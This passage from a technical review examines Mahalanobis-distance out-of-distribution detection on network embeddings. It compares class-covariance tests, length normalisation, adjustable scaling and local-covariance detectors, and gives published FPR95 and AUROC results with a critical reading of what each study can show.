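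The limit applies to each patch separately, and patches in different places can curve in different directions. Twelve patches with 65 directions each would be enough to span 768 dimensions. Little and colleagues also describe a one-dimensional curve that keeps turning in new directions until it spans the whole space. For such data, a global covariance could have substantial variance in every direction even though almost all of the space is empty.

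The directions in which OOD inputs differ from the training data matter as much as the shape of that data in deciding whether a local covariance helps. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's test, a global covariance was enough to detect SVHN images, which stood out in low-variance directions. The near-OOD images in Ren and colleagues' test differed most in high-variance directions. Gaps between curved parts of the data would also lie in high-variance directions, so a local covariance can help more with such images.

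Even with an exact local covariance, ordinary variation in many dimensions can mask a small displacement, as in Ren and colleagues' simulation with a shared covariance. In the plane, Mahalanobis distance using the covariance of a neighbourhood of half-angle 0.1 separates noisy points centred 0.05 inside the circle from those centred on it with an AUROC of about 99.8%. For the same displacement in 768 dimensions, the AUROC is only about 66%.

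## Whether classes in trained networks share a covariance

A shared covariance would be exact if the embeddings of every class spread by the same amount in the same directions, but in the networks researchers have tested, some classes are far more spread out than others. Linderman and colleagues concluded that each class needs its own covariance. Müller and Hein instead divided each embedding by its length so that one covariance fits all classes better.

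### Distances between 1,000 class covariances

Linderman and colleagues compared the covariances of all 1,000 ImageNet classes in pairs, using embeddings from a ViT-B/16 vision transformer. They measured each difference with the Förstner–Moonen distance,

$$d(\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2) = \sqrt{\sum_i (\ln\lambda_i)^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_1^{-1}\Sigma_2$. Each $\lambda_i$ is the ratio of the two classes' variances along one axis, for a set of axes along which neither class has correlations. If the covariances are equal, every ratio is 1 and the distance is 0. The logarithm gives a doubled variance the same weight as a halved one. For the tight and wide classes in the earlier example, with variances 1 and 9 in the plane, both ratios are 9 and the distance is $\sqrt2\,\ln 9 \approx 3.1$.

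Even two estimates of the same covariance differ by chance, so the distances need a baseline. Linderman and colleagues built one from the Wishart distribution, which describes how the sample covariance of Gaussian data varies from sample to sample. They drew 1,000 matrices from it, each as if estimated from a class of average size whose true covariance was the shared one. The distances between the real class covariances were systematically larger than those between the simulated ones.

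Sampling noise alone puts the baseline well above zero. The test used only the 128 directions with the most variance, to save computing time, and ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class. With these numbers, random-matrix theory predicts that two estimates of the same covariance differ in variance by a factor of up to 2.5 in some direction, and that the distance between them is about 5.3. Without sampling noise, two classes would be this far apart if one had 1.6 times the other's variance in every direction.

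The test has two weaknesses. It omits 640 of the 768 directions, the ones with the least variance and therefore the largest weights in the Mahalanobis distance. The baseline also assumes Gaussian embeddings. If the embeddings have heavier tails, with more extreme values than a Gaussian, covariance estimates are noisier and the distances grow even when all classes share a covariance. Shuffling the centred embeddings between classes would give a safer baseline because it would keep the tails.

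The coupled diagonal model has a scale factor for each class because a class's variances along different axes tend to be above or below average together. Linderman and colleagues found this pattern along all but the first few axes, which separate the classes best.

### Heavy tails and unequal lengths

Müller and Hein started from a case in which the more accurate of two networks was worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, had an FPR95 of 58.2% on the near-OOD dataset NINCO with the plain Mahalanobis distance, while an older vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy had 31.3%. The older network was trained with augreg, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation.

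They first looked at the lengths of the embeddings, also called feature norms. If a class is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the squared length of its embeddings averages $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)+\|\mu\|^2$, and in high dimension it is usually close to that value. For example, with 1,024 dimensions, a mean of zero and variance 1 in each dimension, the lengths would average about 32 with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

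Müller and Hein drew artificial embeddings from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B's embeddings to see what the detector's model implies. The lengths of these samples varied little. The lengths of the real training embeddings varied much more, both between and within classes, and had heavy tails. All but one of the four ViT-B/16 networks they compared, the augreg network, showed similarly wide variation.

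They also subtracted the class means and compared what remained with a Gaussian along several directions. The tails were much heavier than a Gaussian's for SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B, another transformer, while the augreg network was close to Gaussian. Because this comparison pools all classes, heavy tails could mean either that the classes are non-Gaussian or that their spreads differ. If half the classes had variance 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the pooled data would have heavy tails even if every class were exactly Gaussian. The variation of lengths within classes is better evidence against the Gaussian model itself.

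### What the deviation score measures

To test directly whether classes share a covariance, Müller and Hein defined a deviation score. For class $c$, let

$$A_c = \Sigma_W^{-1/2}(\Sigma_c-\Sigma_W)\Sigma_W^{-1/2}.$$

Along a direction $u$ in the whitened space, $u^\top A_c u$ is the relative difference between the class's variance and the shared variance. It is 0.5 if the class has 50% more variance. The score squares this difference and averages it over all directions, which gives

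$$\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[(u^\top A_c u)^2\right] = \frac{2\operatorname{tr}(A_c^2)+\operatorname{tr}(A_c)^2}{d(d+2)},$$

and then averages over classes. The result was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3-B and 0.05 for the augreg network. The square roots are easier to interpret: a class's variance typically differed from the shared one by 51%, 49% and 22%.

These values are too large to come from sampling noise alone. For Gaussian classes with equal covariances and $n$ images each, the expected score is about $2/n$, or 0.0016 for ImageNet. Even the augreg network scores about 32 times that. Heavy tails would raise the noise, but probably not 32-fold. The classes therefore have different covariances in all three networks, including the one on which the standard detector works well.

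The formula is also far more sensitive to differences in scale than in shape. If every class covariance is a multiple of the shared one, $\Sigma_c = \gamma_c\Sigma_W$, the score is the average of $(\gamma_c-1)^2$. If a class instead has 50% more variance than the shared covariance in half of 1,024 directions and 50% less in the other half, the differences nearly cancel along a random direction, and the score is only 0.0005. A score of 0.26 is therefore most easily explained by classes that differ in overall variance, as Linderman and colleagues found in a different network.

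In high dimension, such differences in scale strongly affect the standard detector. Suppose again that there are 1,024 dimensions, and that half the classes have 0.5 times the shared variance and half have 1.5 times. The average squared distance from the class mean is then 512 for members of the narrow classes and 1,536 for members of the wide ones. A threshold that accepts 95% of all ID inputs is near 1,620. Almost every rejected ID input comes from a wide class, and an OOD input near a narrow class can have three times that class's average squared distance and still be accepted.

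### Why short embeddings pass

In SwinV2-B, longer embeddings got more anomalous scores, whether the input was in-distribution or out-of-distribution. Müller and Hein found the same relation in ConvNeXt and CLIP networks but not in the augreg network. They attribute this relation to large differences in average embedding length between classes.

An experiment on SwinV2-B confirmed that embedding length affects the score. Müller and Hein multiplied all the OOD embeddings by the same factor and left the ID embeddings unchanged. The detector flagged every OOD input when the embeddings were twice their original length, and none when they were about half that length or less, down to zero.

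The zero vector looks normal, even though it belongs to no class, because most of an ordinary in-distribution input's squared distance comes from small deviations along a thousand directions. The zero vector has none of these deviations, so its distance comes only from the class mean.

For example, suppose the embeddings have 1,024 dimensions and, after whitening, the nearest class has variance 1 in each dimension and a mean 20 units from the origin. Members of the class have an average squared distance of 1,024 from the mean, and the threshold is about 1,100. The table gives the scores for an OOD embedding at right angles to the class mean. At full length, this embedding has a squared length of 1,424, the same as a typical member of the class.

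| Length of the OOD embedding | Squared distance to the class mean | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,424 + 400 = 1,824 | flagged |
| Half | 356 + 400 = 756 | accepted |
| Zero | 0 + 400 = 400 | accepted |

Earlier work suggested that OOD inputs usually have shorter embeddings than ID inputs. Müller and Hein found that this is often false for natural images, since NINCO images tended to have longer embeddings than ImageNet images. Images with little variation, such as a plain black square, do have short embeddings in most networks. This explains why Mahalanobis detectors failed on images that seem trivially easy to identify as OOD. Across 17 synthetic test sets, the plain Mahalanobis distance accepted at least 10% of the images as ID in 5 sets with ConvNeXtV2, 10 with SwinV2 and 14 with CLIP.

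### Scaling every embedding to length 1

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, replaces every embedding $z$ with $z/\|z\|$. It normalizes the training embeddings before computing the class means and the shared covariance, and it also normalizes the embedding of every new input. The method leaves the network unchanged and requires no tuning.

After scaling, a single covariance fits the classes better, but they still don't share one. The deviation score fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT3-B, and it stayed at 0.05 for the augreg network. The square root of this score is the typical difference from the shared variance, which fell from 51% to 35% in SwinV2-B and from 49% to 39% in DeiT3-B. The distributions along individual directions also came closer to a Gaussian, and none of the three networks failed any of the 17 synthetic test sets.

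With SwinV2-B, the detector wrongly rejected ID test images from 634 of the 1,000 classes at the 95% threshold before scaling, and from 728 after. Rejecting 5% of the images at random, with 50 test images per class, would affect about 920 classes, so the rejections remain concentrated in some classes even after scaling.

Müller and Hein then tested 44 ImageNet networks on five OOD datasets. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent.

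| OOD data | Plain | Plain, length 1 | Relative | Relative, length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five datasets | 42.5 | 34.9 | 41.8 | 38.9 |
| NINCO and SSB-hard (near-OOD) | 62.5 | 52.9 | 58.8 | 53.3 |
| NINCO alone | 53.8 | 42.9 | 49.2 | 43.2 |

Scaling lowered the average FPR95 across five datasets in 41 of the 44 networks for the plain distance and in 39 for the relative distance. In 30 networks, the plain distance on scaled embeddings was the best method tested. For a large ConvNeXtV2, scaling cut the FPR95 on NINCO from 34.6% to 18.4%. It also helped in all eight networks trained on CIFAR-100, where the average FPR95 fell from 52.5% to 44.1%.

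Two of the three exceptions were augreg transformers. Scaling raised the average FPR95 from 25.7% to 28.3% for the base-size network and from 21.0% to 23.9% for the large one. Their feature vectors already varied little in length, so scaling had little to correct.

The third exception was a ResNet-50, where the average rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. Scaling helped on near-OOD inputs (75.5% to 65.4%) but hurt on far-OOD inputs (32.2% to 43.0%), so length evidently carried useful information about far-OOD images in this network. *Don't Replace, Complement*, however, reports that scaling greatly improved far-OOD detection for another ResNet-50. Scaling also made the relative distance 8 to 13 points worse on the three largest standard ResNets.

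Whether a shared covariance fits can depend on fine-tuning, even when networks have the same architecture and pretraining data. Two networks started from the same augreg network, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and were fine-tuned on ImageNet with different learning rates and augmentations. The second, augreg2, was slightly more accurate (85.1% compared with 84.5%), but its feature vectors varied widely in length. Its deviation score was 0.14 instead of 0.05, and its FPR95 with the plain distance was 54.2% instead of 25.7%.

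### Do unequal variances explain the failures?

Müller and Hein argue that the plain distance fails when its assumptions don't hold, but their results only partly support this. The table combines deviation scores and average FPR95 for eight of their networks, before and after scaling. All eight were pretrained on a larger dataset, then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Network | Deviation score | FPR95 (%) |
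|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, augreg | 0.05 → 0.05 | 25.7 → 28.3 |
| ViT-B, MIIL training | 0.12 → 0.09 | 47.1 → 30.4 |
| ViT-B, augreg2 | 0.14 → 0.07 | 54.2 → 38.2 |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 0.17 → 0.08 | 43.2 → 28.1 |
| EVA-02-B | 0.21 → 0.14 | 25.5 → 21.0 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 → 0.18 | 25.0 → 21.0 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 → 0.15 | 39.8 → 32.5 |
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 → 0.12 | 41.6 → 26.7 |

EVA-02-B and ConvNeXtV2-B had some of the most unequal class variances, but the plain distance worked as well on them as on the augreg network. The MIIL network had fairly equal variances and a poor FPR95. It gained the most from scaling even though its deviation score barely changed. Over all 11 networks with published scores, the rank correlation between the deviation score and the FPR95 before scaling is close to zero, at about −0.2.

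Unequal class variances are therefore a poor predictor of which networks the plain distance will fail on. Scaling probably also helps because it removes variation in embedding length within each class and prevents OOD inputs from passing as in-distribution merely because their embeddings are short.

### One effect or two

Linderman and colleagues and Müller and Hein may have observed the same effect in different ways. Suppose two classes have the same spread of directions, but the embeddings in one are twice as long. That class then has four times the variance in every direction. A test on the covariances would show that the classes differ in scale, and dividing each embedding by its length would remove the difference.

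Differences in length explain only part of the inequality between class covariances in SwinV2-B. If they were the only cause, the deviation score should have fallen almost to zero, but it fell by about half. The classes must also differ in how widely their directions spread, as one would expect if some categories look more varied than others.

The class scale factor cannot correct for variation in feature-vector length among images of the same class. Dividing each vector by its length removes this variation but leaves differences in directional spread. This may be why the class-specific scale brought only a small near-OOD gain on ImageNet and did worse on far-OOD inputs, whereas scaling to length 1 helped in almost all cases. The results are only loosely comparable because the networks and metrics differ.

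Neither paper reports a test of how much of the difference between classes comes from length. Repeating the Förstner–Moonen test after scaling would show this, as would correlating each class's scale factor with its average length.

### Partial scaling and a predictor from ID data

Janiak and colleagues treat scaling to length 1 as one setting of an adjustable transformation,

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\|z\|^\beta}.$$

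The transformation keeps the direction of an embedding and changes its length from $\|z\|$ to $\|z\|^{1-\beta}$. With $\beta=0$ nothing changes, and with $\beta=1$ every length becomes 1. If one embedding is four times as long as another, the ratio of their lengths becomes 2 at $\beta=0.5$, 1/4 at $\beta=2$ and 16 at $\beta=-1$. Only the ratios matter, since the detector refits its means and covariance after the transformation. The best $\beta$ varied widely between networks and OOD datasets and was sometimes negative.

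To choose $\beta$ without OOD images, they use two measurements of the ID embeddings. The first is the local intrinsic dimension $m$, which estimates how many directions the data occupy near a typical point. Let $r_j$ be the distance from a point to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. The estimate for that point is

$$\left[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_k}{r_j}\right]^{-1},$$

with $k=50$, and $m$ is its average over the dataset. The formula works because the number of points within a radius $r$ grows like $r^m$ on an $m$-dimensional surface. The higher the dimension, the more the neighbours crowd near the largest distance. In 20 dimensions, about half of them lie at more than 96% of it.

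The second measurement is the slope $s$ of the within-class spectrum, found by fitting a straight line to the natural logarithms of the shared covariance's eigenvalues against their rank, from largest to smallest. A slope of −0.005 means that the variance falls by about 0.5% from one direction to the next, or by a factor of about 46 over 768 directions. With this slope and $m = 20$, the product $m|s|$ is 0.1, a typical value for the four networks whose curves Janiak and colleagues showed at ICML in 2026.

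Networks with a lower $m|s|$ tended to have a lower FPR95, with a correlation of about 0.85 in magnitude. Janiak and colleagues interpret $m|s|$ as a trade-off between local dimension and class compactness. A simpler explanation for the slope's effect is that a steep spectrum has very small eigenvalues, and the Mahalanobis distance magnifies error or noise along the corresponding eigenvectors.

The rule for choosing $\beta$ has four steps:

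1. For each $\beta$ on a grid from −2 to 2, transform a held-out part of the training embeddings and compute $P(\beta)=m|s|$.
2. Average the values of $P$ at the two ends of the grid.
3. Choose the $\beta$ between the ends at which $P$ differs most from this average.
4. If $P$ has no clear peak or trough, choose the $\beta$ with the highest $P$.

### Results of the adjustable scaling

The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over the same five OOD datasets. "Chosen" means the $\beta$ that the rule selects separately for each network. The first row covers 12 networks whose final training was on ImageNet, and the second covers all 21 in the extended comparison.

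| Networks | Plain: β = 0 | β = 1 | Chosen | Relative: β = 0 | β = 1 | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 | 37.2 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 37.2 | 36.1 | 35.8 |
| Average of 21 | 40.4 | 37.6 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 37.3 |
| ViT-B, augreg | 35.7 | 38.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 37.5 |
| ViT-L, augreg | 25.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 | 26.9 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 33.5 | 27.8 | 26.4 | 32.5 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
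| EVA-02-L | 37.0 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 31.6 |

Most of the gain comes from scaling to length 1. For the plain distance, choosing $\beta$ lowers the average by a further 0.7 points over 12 networks and 0.4 points over 21. Choosing $\beta$ does better than $\beta=1$ on 13 of the 21 networks, ties on two and does worse on six. Janiak and colleagues report that, over the 12 networks, the extra gain is larger on near-OOD inputs (from 59.0% to 57.8%) than on far-OOD inputs (from 20.6% to 20.2%).

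The augreg networks provide the strongest evidence for the rule. Janiak and colleagues confirm that scaling features to length 1 harms the plain distance on both networks, and their rule avoids this loss using only ID data. On EVA-02-L, however, the $\beta$ it chooses performs worse than either fixed setting. Their absolute values are not comparable with those of Müller and Hein. For the base-size augreg network without scaling, Janiak and colleagues report 35.7%, while Müller and Hein measured 25.7%.

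### What a correlation across networks can show

If the correlation between $m|s|$ and FPR95 holds for new networks, an engineer could compute $m|s|$ for several candidate networks and prefer those with low values, without collecting any OOD images.

A correlation of 0.85 probably overstates how well this would work. The product came from a search through 17 measures, most of which can be computed for several covariance matrices, and the best of many candidates tends to look better than it is. The networks are also not independent, since six of the 21 in the extended comparison are versions of EVA-02 and four are versions of DeiT3. Testing the product on networks that were not used in the search would be fairer.

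The correlation also does not show that lowering $m|s|$ in a given network would improve detection. Networks differ in architecture, pretraining data and fine-tuning, any of which could affect both the geometry and the FPR95. The selection rule gives another reason for doubt. Low values of $m|s|$ are better across networks, but within a network the curve $P(\beta)$ usually has a peak, and the rule then picks the highest value. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the relation across networks need not determine the best $\beta$ within one.

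The proposed explanation for the behaviour within a network is the variance of the logarithm of the ID scores. If ID scores vary widely, the threshold that accepts 95% of them is high, and more OOD inputs fall below it. As $\beta$ rose, this variance increased in a ViT but decreased in BEiTv2 and CLIP networks, which may be why these networks need different settings. A formula based on $m$ and the spectrum's slope and curvature tracked the variance only moderately well, with a median rank correlation of 0.54 within a network, even though its three coefficients were fitted separately to each network.

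Similarly, the lack of correlation between Müller and Hein's deviation score and FPR95 across 11 networks doesn't prove that unequal class variances are harmless in any one of them. Experiments that change a single thing within one network, such as multiplying the OOD embeddings by a constant, are more informative. Dividing all embeddings by their length can also be tested within one network, but it changes the tails, the class variances and the scores of short embeddings at once, so the test can't show which of these changes improves detection.

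## Whether local estimates detect better on real embeddings

On a curve in the plane, a neighbourhood covariance detects points that a global covariance misses. This advantage may not carry over to real embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions and give a detector few neighbours to estimate the covariance from. It is also hard to measure, because most local detectors differ from the standard one both in adapting the distance to the neighbourhood and in measuring it to a nearby training point instead of a class mean. The table sorts five detectors by these two choices.

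| Detector | Measures the distance to | Weights of the directions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Mahalanobis | the nearest class mean | shared covariance |
| k-nearest-neighbour | the k-th nearest training point | all equal |
| Local outlier factor | the k nearest training points, relative to their own spacing | all equal |
| *Mahalanobis PatchCore* | the nearest stored training patch | total covariance |
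| Ahmadian and colleagues | the nearest training point | neighbourhood covariance |

If the last detector beats the first, the result does not show whether the search or the covariance was responsible.

### Nearest neighbours without a covariance

The local outlier factor is a ratio of local densities. Let $r_k(z_j)$ be the distance from training point $z_j$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. The local density at $z$ is

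$$\rho(z) = \left[\frac1k\sum_{j\,\in\,\mathrm{NN}_k(z)}\max\left(\|z-z_j\|,\; r_k(z_j)\right)\right]^{-1},$$

and the factor is the average density of the neighbours divided by $\rho(z)$. A value near 1 means that the input is about as closely surrounded as its neighbours are. If those neighbours are typically 1 apart, an input at a distance of 4 from them has a factor of about 4. If they are 4 apart, its factor is about 1. The method adapts to the scale of a neighbourhood but not to its orientation.

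Its lead over the Mahalanobis detector in the 2022 simulation by Maciejewski and colleagues came mainly from a bad covariance estimate. The simulation provides no evidence for a local covariance, because neither method used one.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the k-nearest-neighbour distance with the standard Mahalanobis distance on trained networks. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over six OOD datasets.

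| ID data | Network | Mahalanobis | k-nearest-neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 85.9 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 90.9 | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 77.6 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 79.4 | 86.3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 68.4 | 84.4 |
| ImageNet | ViT | 94.3 | 92.6 |
| ImageNet | SwinV2-B | 87.9 | 85.1 |
| ImageNet | DeiT | 84.0 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet | DINO | 91.6 | 85.0 |

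The nearest-neighbour distance did better than the Mahalanobis distance on all five convolutional networks and worse on all four transformers. Much of its lead on the convolutional networks disappears when the Mahalanobis distance is also computed on embeddings scaled to length 1. With that change, the Mahalanobis distance reached 95.2% on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, 89.5% on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet and 82.5% on ResNet-50, trailing by about two points on two of these networks and leading by two on the third. Searching for neighbours therefore does not reliably improve detection by itself.

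### The locally adapted likelihood ratio

Ahmadian and colleagues combine a nearest-neighbour search with a local covariance. Their detector works on a frozen vision transformer and needs no class labels:

1. Scale every embedding to length 1, then rescale each coordinate to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training set.
2. Find the training embedding $\hat z$ nearest to the new input $z$ by Euclidean distance, and estimate the diagonal neighbourhood covariance around it from its ten nearest neighbours. Add a small constant to each entry to get the local variances $v_i$.
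3. Fit a second Gaussian to the whole training set, with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $b_i$ for each coordinate.
4. Take the log density of $z$ under the second Gaussian and subtract its log density under the local one.

Apart from a constant, the result is

$$s(z) = \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[\frac{(z_i-\hat z_i)^2}{v_i} + \log v_i - \frac{(z_i-\mu_i)^2}{b_i}\right].$$

The first term is a Mahalanobis distance to the nearest neighbour. The second is the log-determinant, which makes tight and diffuse neighbourhoods comparable. The third has the same purpose as the subtraction in the relative Mahalanobis distance. If two inputs are equally far from their nearest neighbours in equally tight neighbourhoods, the one in an outlying part of the training data gets the lower score.

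The diagonal matrix and the small constant are the only regularisation. Ahmadian and colleagues also tried full covariance matrices with shrinkage and found no improvement, which they attribute to having few neighbours and many dimensions.

Locally, the embeddings appear to lie near a low-dimensional manifold, but the detector can hardly follow it because its covariance is diagonal. Suppose a neighbourhood is a flat, randomly oriented 20-dimensional patch in 768 dimensions, with equal variance in every direction along it. Even with exact values for the $v_i$, a step off the patch adds on average only about 11% more to the first term than an equal step along it. With ten Gaussian neighbours, each $v_i$ also has a standard error of about 45%. Any gain on real embeddings must come largely from coordinates that vary a lot in some neighbourhoods and little in others.

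### What the local variances add

The tests used photographs of birds, flowers and food, and microscope images of lymph-node tissue. For the photographs, half of the classes were in-distribution and half were OOD, so the detector had to recognise, for example, unfamiliar species of birds. For the tissue, images with metastatic cancer were OOD. The table gives AUROC in percent for a DINO transformer without fine-tuning. The photograph results are averages over five ways of splitting the classes.

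| Score | Birds | Flowers | Food | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance to the nearest neighbour | 66.0 | 80.3 | 63.3 | 62.2 |
| k-NNN | 69.8 | 90.1 | 66.5 | 74.9 |
| Locally adapted likelihood ratio | 71.3 | 91.8 | 66.4 | 80.2 |
| Mahalanobis, 100 clusters | 63.7 | 81.6 | 59.1 | 68.8 |

Comparing the first two rows best isolates the effect of the local covariance. Both methods start from the same nearest-neighbour search, but the version of Nizan and Tal's k-NNN tested here also weights each coordinate by its local variance, without a likelihood ratio. This weighting raises the average AUROC by 7.4 points. The likelihood-ratio method scores another 2.1 points higher, though it also differs from k-NNN in the number of neighbours and the scaling of the coordinates. When Ahmadian and colleagues removed either the local variances or the ratio from their method, performance generally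 fell.

Unequal coordinate scales do not explain the gain. The researchers also divided each coordinate by its standard deviation over the whole training set before the Euclidean search, which amounts to using a global diagonal covariance. This scaling gave a lower average AUROC than the plain search.

The method in the last row allows an indirect comparison with a full global covariance. It groups the training embeddings into clusters and fits a covariance to each, so with one cluster it is the Mahalanobis distance under the total covariance. Of 1, 50 and 100 clusters, 100 had the best average, at 68.3%, so the total covariance averaged at most that. The likelihood ratio averaged 77.4%. Sampling error in the total covariance should explain little of this gap, because even the flower dataset has about 2,900 training images for 768 dimensions.

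All these results are somewhat optimistic, because Ahmadian and colleagues chose every method's settings on the test data. The advantage is also less consistent when measured by FPR95. On flowers, the likelihood ratio had an FPR95 of 31.2%, compared with 60.3% for Euclidean distance, but on birds its FPR95 was higher, at 82.7% compared with 80.5%.

### When Euclidean distance catches up

The gain from local variances depends on the embeddings. Ahmadian and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on the ID images for 20 epochs, still without labels, and repeated the test on one split of each dataset. The table gives the average AUROC in percent.

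| Score | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance to the nearest neighbour | 68.1 | 78.8 |
| k-NNN | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Locally adapted likelihood ratio | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| Mahalanobis, 100 clusters | 68.0 | 77.4 |

Local weighting alone improved detection by 8.5 points before fine-tuning but worsened it by 2.2 points afterwards. The full likelihood ratio still had the best average after fine-tuning, but its lead shrank from 10.7 points to 2.7, and Euclidean distance beat it on food images (80.5% against 77.2%). This is probably because fine-tuning moves similar images closer together, so Euclidean distance is often enough, as it was on the densely sampled circle.

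The result also depends on the network. On a DINO ResNet-50 without fine-tuning, the likelihood ratio beat Euclidean distance by only 2.6 points on average. For far-OOD inputs from a different dataset, such as flowers for a detector fitted to birds, Euclidean distance was slightly better on all four pairs, with AUROCs of 99.9% to 100% compared with 98.3% to 99.4% for the likelihood ratio.

### One global covariance inside a nearest-neighbour search

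A nearest-neighbour search can follow a curved manifold without any local covariance, and a global covariance can still correct for directions with unequal variance. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* combines the two to find defects in manufactured products. PatchCore, the method it modifies, cuts each image into overlapping patches, stores embeddings of patches from normal products and scores a new patch by its distance to the nearest stored one. The Mahalanobis version adds a few steps:

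1. Reduce the 1,024-dimensional patch embeddings to the directions that hold 99% of their variance.
2. Estimate one covariance from all normal patches, with a fixed shrinkage weight of 0.07.
3. Whiten the embeddings with this covariance and store 1,000 patches that cover the normal data as evenly as possible.
4. Score each patch of a new image by its squared distance to the nearest stored patch. The image's score is that of its most anomalous patch, adjusted for how close the other stored patches are.

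A control used the same reduction and limit on stored patches but searched by Euclidean distance, so the comparison isolates the effect of the covariance. On MVTec AD, a public benchmark with 15 kinds of products and surfaces, using the covariance raised the average AUROC from 97.9% to 98.9%. About two-thirds of this gain came from the screw category, where AUROC rose from 83.6% to 93.7%. On three private datasets of pharmaceutical products, the average rose from 98.1% to 98.6%.

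How well the stored patches covered the normal data mattered at least as much. Storing 5,000 patches instead of 1,000, and keeping more candidates while selecting them, raised the average on the pharmaceutical datasets to 99.3%. The original PatchCore, which selects its patches from the complete pool and uses Euclidean distance, reached 99.6% on those datasets and 99.1% on MVTec AD.

The experiments do not include a local covariance, while Ahmadian and colleagues did not report a nearest-neighbour search with a full global covariance. We therefore lack the most informative comparison, which would run the same search on the same embeddings with each type of covariance.

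### A covariance adjusted to each input

Guo and colleagues keep the distance to class means but adjust the covariance for each input. They are concerned that outliers in the training data inflate the variance in some directions, which would hide OOD inputs that deviate along them. They scale the embeddings to length 1, then project the new input $z$ onto the lowest-variance eigenvectors of the shared covariance to get $z_r$. They then replace $\Sigma_W$ with $\Sigma_W - z_r z_r^\top$, which is meant to shrink the variance along $z_r$ so that a deviation in that direction counts for more.

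The algebra gives a different result. The adjusted squared distance to class $c$ is

$$D_c^2(z) - \frac{\left((z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}z_r\right)^2}{p-1}, \qquad p = z_r^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}z_r,$$

and in the ImageNet networks that Guo and colleagues examined, $p$ was far above 1. The subtraction then removes more variance than there is. For example, let the variance along $z_r$ be 0.01, the length of $z_r$ be 0.5 and the class mean be 0 in that direction. The variance becomes $0.01 - 0.25 = -0.24$, and the direction's contribution to the squared distance falls from 25 to about −1. The adjustment thus makes the detector nearly ignore how far the input deviates along $z_r$. In the low-variance directions, what remains depends mostly on the angle between the whitened input and the whitened class mean.

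The method resembles removing low-variance directions, except that it removes a different direction for each input. It does not estimate a neighbourhood covariance, since it uses no training points near the input.

On the four ImageNet transformers in the earlier table, the method improved on the standard Mahalanobis distance by at most one point of AUROC. On ResNet-50, AUROC rose from 68.4% to 87.4%, but scaling the embeddings to length 1 accounts for 14 of those 19 points. No test uses the shared covariance on scaled embeddings without the adjustment, so the full method's results do not isolate the adjustment's effect.

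The only controlled comparison tests a version that appears to use the total covariance. The adjustment in low-variance directions raised AUROC from 82.5% to 87.3% on ResNet-50, but lowered it from 92.5% to 82.7% on the vision transformer and also worsened detection on both DenseNets.

Guo and colleagues tested near-OOD detection with ResNet-18 networks on four CIFAR pairs. The adjusted distance averaged 79.8%, compared with 68.8% for the standard distance and 85.4% for the k-nearest-neighbour distance. Applying the adjustment to the relative Mahalanobis distance raised its score from 84.7% to 85.5%.

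### Global and local detectors on larger encoders

Barkley and colleagues asked whether the choice between global and local detection still matters as pretrained encoders improve. Their study, from May 2026, covers 59 combinations of encoder and task in vision and language, all without labels or fine-tuning. The global detector is the Mahalanobis distance under the total covariance. The local one, ReSCOPED, learns the density of the embeddings instead of estimating a covariance:

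1. Train a small diffusion model on the ID embeddings. It learns to remove added noise, and from it one can compute the gradient of the log density, $g(z)$, for slightly noisy data.
2. For each embedding, divide $\|g(z)\|^2$ by the curvature of the log density at that point, which is minus the sum of its second derivatives.
3. Record which values of this ratio are common among the training embeddings, and flag inputs whose ratio is rare.

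ReSCOPED differs from the global detector in more than being local. For Gaussian data without added noise, its ratio would be

$$T(z) = \frac{\sum_i y_i^2/\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\lambda_i}.$$

It divides each squared displacement by the squared variance, so it emphasises low-variance directions even more than the Mahalanobis distance does. It flags unusually low values as well as high ones. The two detectors would therefore disagree even if the data had no local structure.

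The next table gives AUROC in percent, with the global detector first and ReSCOPED second. The vision encoders are three sizes of DINOv3, a transformer trained without labels. The language encoders are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and SST consists of sentences from film reviews.

| ID data | OOD data | Small | Medium | Large |
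|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard and NINCO | 70.7 / 61.4 | 79.7 / 83.4 | 88.7 / 88.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.4 / 86.4 | 92.3 / 91.9 | 97.0 / 96.9 |
| CLINC150 | Other requests | 85.6 / 85.6 | 86.7 / 86.1 | 90.3 / 90.0 |
| SST | Other text sources | 93.9 / 76.4 | 93.4 / 87.6 | 95.1 / 94.9 |

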